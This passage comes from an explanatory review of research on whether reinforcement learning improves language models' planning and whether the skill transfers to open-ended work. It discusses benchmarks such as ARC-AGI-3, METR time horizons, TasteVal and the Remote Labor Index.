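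Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of the original length, but did not improve their pass@128. It improved pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42% when the training problems needed 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models had practised. Training on much harder problems didn't work as well. The team also changed the setting of the problems, for instance from a zoo to a school. After reinforcement learning, the models could apply a skill in a new setting if about 1% of the original training text had used that setting, but not if the share was 0.1% or less. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about the problems they studied.

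Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows how a model can have all the parts of a solution and still not learn to combine them. Qu taught small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so applying them in turn changes 52814 to 28145 and then to 58145. The models could do either operation almost perfectly. Some had also seen 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. All then received the same reinforcement learning on combined problems, with these single-attempt success rates:

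| Combined examples seen first | Qwen3-1.7B, before and after | Gemma-3-1B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

The apparent exception in the first row fits the pattern, because Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, which gave the training something to reinforce. Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the model can do beforehand.

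GRPO can learn a task only if the model sometimes succeeds at it, because a group of attempts that all fail has no advantage to learn from. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge for much the same reason. Long plans make the problem worse. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 20-step plan about once in 87 attempts, but a 50-step plan only about once in 70,000. If practice on shorter plans raised its accuracy to 95% per step, it would complete the 50-step plan about once in 13 attempts. Gradually increasing the difficulty could therefore make long plans learnable, provided the skill carries over from short ones.

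A teacher can also give reinforcement learning a starting point. Cai and colleagues had a model attempt problems repeatedly to find those at or just beyond the limit of its ability. They gave it worked solutions to 20 of these problems and then used reinforcement learning, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The improvement can't all be credited to reward, because the models also learned from solutions they hadn't produced themselves.

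### Learning routes and recipes

Most of that evidence concerns mathematics. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses planning directly, as finding a route through a network of places. In Blocksworld, each place is an arrangement of blocks and each link is a legal move.

They proved that supervised fine-tuning, in this setting, only reproduces the frequencies in the training data. If four examples have the same target and current place, and three go to Y next while one goes to Z, the model will choose Y 75% of the time. If no example has that combination, the training doesn't determine what the model does. A model trained on routes from A to B and from B to C may therefore still fail to produce a route from A to C.

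When the reward is 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise, a basic reinforcement learning update is the same as supervised training on the model's own successful routes. Reinforcement learning's advantage comes from exploration, which keeps producing valid routes that were missing from the original examples. In the team's experiments, accuracy on unfamiliar pairs of places rose with reinforcement learning and fell with further supervised training on the original examples.

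But the model also lost variety. Even after it had solved every training problem, its output kept narrowing until it produced only one route for each pair, and its accuracy on unfamiliar pairs began to decline. This loss of variety probably explains why the base models do better when given many attempts. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved variety but limited accuracy.

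Wang and colleagues found that Q-learning could avoid the trade-off if it received feedback on each step. They gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for an impossible move. The model's score for each possible next place then approaches

score = L + R − 1

L is 1 if the move is legal and 0 if not, and R is 1 if the target can be reached from the new place and 0 if not. Every legal move that leaves the target reachable therefore scores 1, so the scores don't favor one valid route over another. Although the method is model-free, its scores record which moves are legal and which places lead to the target. When the only reward was for a complete valid route, Q-learning failed almost entirely. The experiments used a tiny, one-layer network, so they explain a mechanism but don't predict what a large model will do.

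In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on longer crafting tasks, in which an agent combines materials over as many as 20 steps to make a target item. One version wrote only its next action, while another first wrote out the target's recipe, the missing ingredients and how to make them. Writing this out first raised the success rate by 45.8 percentage points on tasks of nine or more steps, compared with 9.4 points on tasks of up to five steps.

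The models learned this habit by imitation and did not extend it to longer tasks by themselves. A model trained only on short tasks solved none of the long ones. With a small amount of long-task data available, success within eight attempts rose to 11.5%.

The team then applied GRPO to three models that had learned from examples of different quality. For comparison, they trained each model with a teacher that gave feedback on every token. The figures are average success rates over short, medium and long tasks.

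| Share of good examples | Before | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on long tasks | Teacher on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Half | 26.1% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| A third | 15.2% | 22.6% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

GRPO brought no improvement when all the examples were good. It helped most when the model had learned both good and bad habits, because it could favour the good ones. In the last row it failed on long tasks, where good and bad actions are mixed and a single reward at the end doesn't show which were good. Men and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is good at selecting general ways of planning that a model has already learned, but poor at teaching specific knowledge, such as a new recipe. They also doubt that pass@k measures the limits of a model's ability on long tasks, since the model may have learned a successful plan but produce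 it too rarely for it to appear in any practical number of attempts.

### Planning inside the network

A language model may also plan without writing the plan down. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude, when writing rhyming verse, chose the rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen test for this kind of planning, in which a later word shapes the words before it. The planning covers only a line of verse, though, and the result doesn't show whether Claude learned this from predicting text or from reinforcement learning.

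The internal evidence is weaker for formal planning problems. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states of openly available models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own stated judgements were right 50% of the time. The models seem to hold some information that they don't use in their answers. As with the Sokoban agents, a successful probe doesn't prove that a network plans, and this comparison didn't test whether changing the information would change the answer.

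The same team analyzed the models' answers to 1,040 questions about planning and found that two separate abilities explained them better than one. The first is working out which actions are possible now and what they would change. The second is working out what can ever be reached, and what must happen along the way in any successful plan. The team's statistical model multiplies the chances of meeting a question's demands on each ability, so a language model with a 90% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second would have an 18% chance of answering correctly.

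Larger models and longer written reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. Asking a model to keep files of visited states and dead ends didn't help much either. This may be related to the trouble models had with impossible tasks in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, since recognising an impossible task means realising that no sequence of actions reaches the goal. But Huang and colleagues tested models with at most 27 billion parameters, and their findings may not hold for the strongest systems, given that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on long formal problems.

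### Language models as simulators

A language model can also supply the predictions for a more conventional planner. In decision-time planning, an agent prompts the language model to predict the results of several possible actions in the current situation, then chooses one. Developers can also use the predictions for background planning, where the agent practises on predicted results, as Dreamer does with its own model.

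Yang gives the example of models that predict what a piece of code will do without running it. An agent that operates a computer could also practise on a simulated one, where a mistake can't lose real money. Yang also suggests predicting how long each action would take, so that an agent could try quick experiments before starting one that takes hours. These approaches are closer to MuZero's planning than GRPO is, because the agent uses an explicit model.

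However, adding search doesn't guarantee better plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a language model searches over several possible continuations of its reasoning. It used roughly ten times as many tokens as asking the model directly for a plan, with no clear improvement. One possible reason is that the same model both proposes and judges the steps, so it can repeat its own mistakes. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, used the exact rules of the game to correct errors.

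## Do planning skills trained on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work?

No program can tell whether a research agenda is worth pursuing or whether a company should enter a new market. If reinforcement learning teaches language models to plan only on tasks a computer can check, and the skill doesn't carry over, it won't help with much of the work people do. In small experiments, training models on games has improved their answers to maths and science questions that the training didn't include, but those questions also have definite answers. The largest models are improving at work that only people can judge, though they are less dependable at it than at checkable work. The published evidence doesn't show how much of that improvement comes from reinforcement learning.

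### From games to other problems

In the most informative experiment, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), language models played three very simple games: noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn Poker, which has three cards and a single round of betting. The same model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The only reward came at the end of each game, and one player's gain was the other's loss.

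Some roles are easier to win from than others, such as going first in noughts and crosses. Training therefore compares each result R with b, a running average for that game and that role:

advantage = R − b

If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a draw has an advantage of −0.4 for the first player and 0.4 for the second. Without these separate averages, the models began leaving their reasoning blank after about 200 training steps.

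The team then tested the models on six sets of maths problems, one set of advanced science questions and one set of questions covering many subjects. As a control, they trained other copies of the models to imitate 25,000 expert games played by a larger model. These are the average scores for a model with four billion parameters.

| Training | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 34.0% |
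| Imitating expert games of Kuhn Poker | 37.4% |
| Imitating expert games of all three | 39.7% |
| Self-play at Kuhn Poker | 43.4% |
| Self-play at all three | 44.5% |

Imitation alone raised the score by 5.7 points, so the games are useful training material regardless of the training method. Self-play added another 4.8 points. Training against fixed opponents didn't work, because the models learned to exploit a single strategy.

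Learning a three-card poker game helps models with maths, and Liu and colleagues found examples of the same habits in the models' reasoning about both, such as working through cases one by one and weighing outcomes by their probability. Suppose a poker player holds the middle card, the pot contains two chips and the opponent bets one. If the opponent is bluffing, which has probability p, calling gains three chips compared with folding. Otherwise it loses one. Calling is therefore worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 chips on average, so it is better than folding if p is above a quarter. A model that learns to reason this way at poker can use the same calculation in a probability question.

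Some of the gain may come just from practice at answering questions. A base model has had little of it, so any training that gets the model to reason at length before answering could raise its score. In line with this, a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions gained only 2 points. But a model that had already been trained to reason improved too, so practice at answering can't easily explain the whole gain.

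Answering maths questions well is also not the same as planning well. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) comes closer to testing planning. It reports that reinforcement learning on games improved language models at Blocksworld and at WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a suitable product on a simulated shopping site. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports a similar effect for models that take images as input. After practising visual games, they did better at maths problems with pictures and at questions from many academic subjects, though the result depended heavily on how the researchers worded the prompts and designed the reward.

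In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), one agent trained on Minesweeper and then played FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling through holes in the ice. Another agent did the reverse. Both improved as they played the new game, even though their networks' weights no longer changed. But the two games are similar, since both are played on small grids with hazards.

These experiments show some transfer of skill, which AlphaZero and MuZero never showed, but the test tasks still had a right answer or a clear goal.

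### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Chollet objected that a game-playing program's skill at a task reveals little about how efficiently it can learn new ones. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark meant to measure that efficiency using turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to find out what each control does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

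GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* traces some of the early failures to bad world models. The models often worked out what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the whole game worked.

Later in the year, GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its score depended on the software used to run it. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, OpenAI's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

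| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's software |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's software and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level on 96% of levels, based on ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions than that median. Astra learned each new game within a single attempt, though only after a vast amount of earlier training, whereas DreamerV3 needed about 1,400 hours of play to learn to find diamonds.

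Astra's notes look like a planner's. They listed objects, rules and sequences of future moves in a shorthand that Astra invented as it went. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote its own search programs. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. EMPA planned in much the same way, but its designers had given it a language for describing games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another system, Tycho, that can build an executable model of a game, test it against observations and plan with it. Tycho scored 100% on the public games.

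This resolves much of the doubt about unfamiliar rules. It doesn't show what happens when goals are unclear or results are unpredictable, because every ARC-AGI-3 game has a clear goal and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize makes this point too and doesn't treat the score as proof of general intelligence.

### How long a task can models finish?

Open-ended work usually takes longer than a puzzle. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that models can handle. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to the model, and fit a curve that can be written as

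chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance at a 27-hour task and a 75% chance at a nine-hour one. It reaches 80% only on tasks of 6.75 hours or less. These are all human working times, and the model may work much faster.

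Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models' time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. METR (2026) wrote in an earlier note on its method that its confidence intervals often spanned a factor of two in each direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons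 by a factor of 2.3.

A long horizon suggests that a model can keep working toward a goal through many dependent steps, but it doesn't show how far ahead the model plans. A programming agent can finish a long task through many short plans by making a change, running the tests and fixing whatever broke, much as PlaNet replans after every action.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of how its original benchmark differs from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Each of these makes planning easier. A plan for a negotiation, for example, has to allow for the other side's response.

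Kinniment and colleagues also report progress on tasks that are hard to score, though models perform worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

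OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar gap. The estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Despite this improvement, an agent that fails at slightly more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks has a horizon of a few hours at most, far short of 27 hours. The two horizons are based on different tasks and standards of success, so their ratio is only a rough guide. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data of this kind that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a real task AI can handle.

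Success depended on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

### Choosing the next experiment

Research is a good test of planning because researchers have limited computing time and must predict which experiments will be most useful. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models' planning on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed model wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

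The researchers recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same budget and the same coding model, and kept the best human attempt at each problem. They scored each model on how efficiently it used computing power. A model scores 2 if it needs 20 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

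The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mostly become faster at reaching a good result, with smaller gains in final quality.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction by giving models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asking for the scores. Repeating the previous score in the same run gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale, and random variation alone would cause an error of at least 0.211. The best models' error was about halfway between these two figures. These models can therefore predict the results of experiments to some extent, which a planner needs to do.

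More time to think may help too. When the team had Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. The model also began writing down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early.

In these results, the models had a score to aim for. In four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data used to check progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models usually responded by building their own tests, and Opus 5.0 built better ones. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts used for comparison could see their scores, and they might also have slowed down without them. Still, the experiment changed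 only the score, and both models became roughly half as efficient without it.

None of the 540 submissions that the team classified contained a component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this is weak evidence about whether people are more inventive. The models had one clear weakness in judgement. The best experts repeated an experiment to see how much its result varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

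### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis says that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This limits how far the primes can stray from their average spacing. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines long in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*.

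Only two years earlier, AlphaProof was solving problems written for school students. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes well beyond practised exercises, since nobody knew which approach would work, or whether any would. This is strong evidence against the view that models trained on checkable problems can only repeat familiar kinds of solution. But mathematics is open-ended only in the choice of approach, because the goal is stated exactly and Lean can check every step.

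### Work that people have to judge

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project. The models have to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would, and they are graded by the standards applied to people.

In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the available marks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Similar benchmark scores therefore don't guarantee equally good work.

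The models' mistakes in research tasks resemble failures of planning. The models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A planner that misjudges results gains little from considering more options, just as MuZero played worse when a broad search relied on poor value estimates. In programming, a failed test corrects that misjudgement, but there is no comparable check when a model overrates its own report. However, Epoch is a single employer with high standards, and 82% of the marks may be enough to save its staff considerable time.

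The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. Its 240 real projects come from the freelancing site Upwork and took people 29 hours on average. Professionals judge whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that the highest completion rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, when Fable 5.2 led and the runner-up completed 21.3%. Projects with many files that have to fit together, such as the plans and 3D model of a house, remained among the hardest.

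This is probably the best public evidence that models are getting better at long projects that have no automatic score. But the index leaves out months-long assignments and conversations with clients, and those are where plans most often have to change.

Evidence from longer projects is more anecdotal. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes how an Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 design an operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. That took impressive organisation, but much of an operating system can be tested automatically, and Anthropic chose to publicise this example. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a request for a business that would earn $20,000 in a year. Fable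 5.2 compared 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming public works, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. The year of sales that would show whether the plan was any good hadn't happened yet.

Reliability is a problem even on short tasks. ShellBench gives agents everyday jobs involving emails, calendars and receipts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it tried each task three times and succeeded every time on fewer than half of them. In one task, agents failed to account for picking up a child from school 79.5% of the time.

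### Why it is hard to credit reinforcement learning

These results could all be evidence that planning skills carry over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, but they could also have other causes. Between one model and the next, a company may change the pretraining text, the network's size, the reinforcement learning and the software that runs the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their effects.

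Supporting software alone can greatly change a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort, it raised Astra's by 36 points with no change to the network. In ShellBench, Astra beat Fable 5.2 in one software environment and lost to it in another. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks account for much of the recent progress on METR's tasks. If so, part of the planning happens in ordinary programs outside the network.

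Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI capabilities on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. This is consistent with reinforcement learning having caused the acceleration, and it suggests that the benefit has stayed fairly close to the tasks used in training. But companies have also put extra effort into programming and mathematics in other ways, which could explain the pattern too.

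*METR Time Horizons* makes a stronger claim, that a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning caused the faster growth in time horizons. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of all computing and can no longer grow so fast. By November 2026, horizons were still growing about tenfold a year. A later slowdown would support the claim, although it could have many other causes.

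Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments. If so, the improvement on TasteVal is a case of transfer, but it could come from reinforcement learning on code or from reading more research papers. Similarly, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 got better at controlling robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, and it scored 64.9% on a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Nobody has published which change between the two versions was responsible.

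A laboratory could find out by making three copies of one pretrained model:

- The first gets reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
- The second learns to imitate good solutions to the same tasks.
- The third continues to learn from ordinary text.

Each copy would get the same amount of computing and run in the same software afterwards, and none would be trained on open-ended work. Graders who didn't know which copy produced which result would then score all three on projects like Epoch's. Repeating this with small and large models would show whether the effect depends on model size.

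Suppose the first copy beat the second by 20 points on new checkable tasks but by only 3 points on open-ended ones. That would suggest that reinforcement learning taught the model a lot that imitation didn't, but that little of it carried over. A lead of 15 points on the open-ended tasks would suggest that the skill is much more general. To test planning in particular, some projects should change halfway through, such as when a supplier drops out or the budget shrinks. As at the fork where the prize shrank, an agent that predicts consequences should adapt faster than one that repeats what used to work.

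Liu and colleagues' study of self-play and imitation in small models made part of this comparison, but its tests all had definite answers. The same comparison with a leading model would require its pretrained version and a great deal of computing, which few people outside the companies have. Even invited evaluators can publish only part of what they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.
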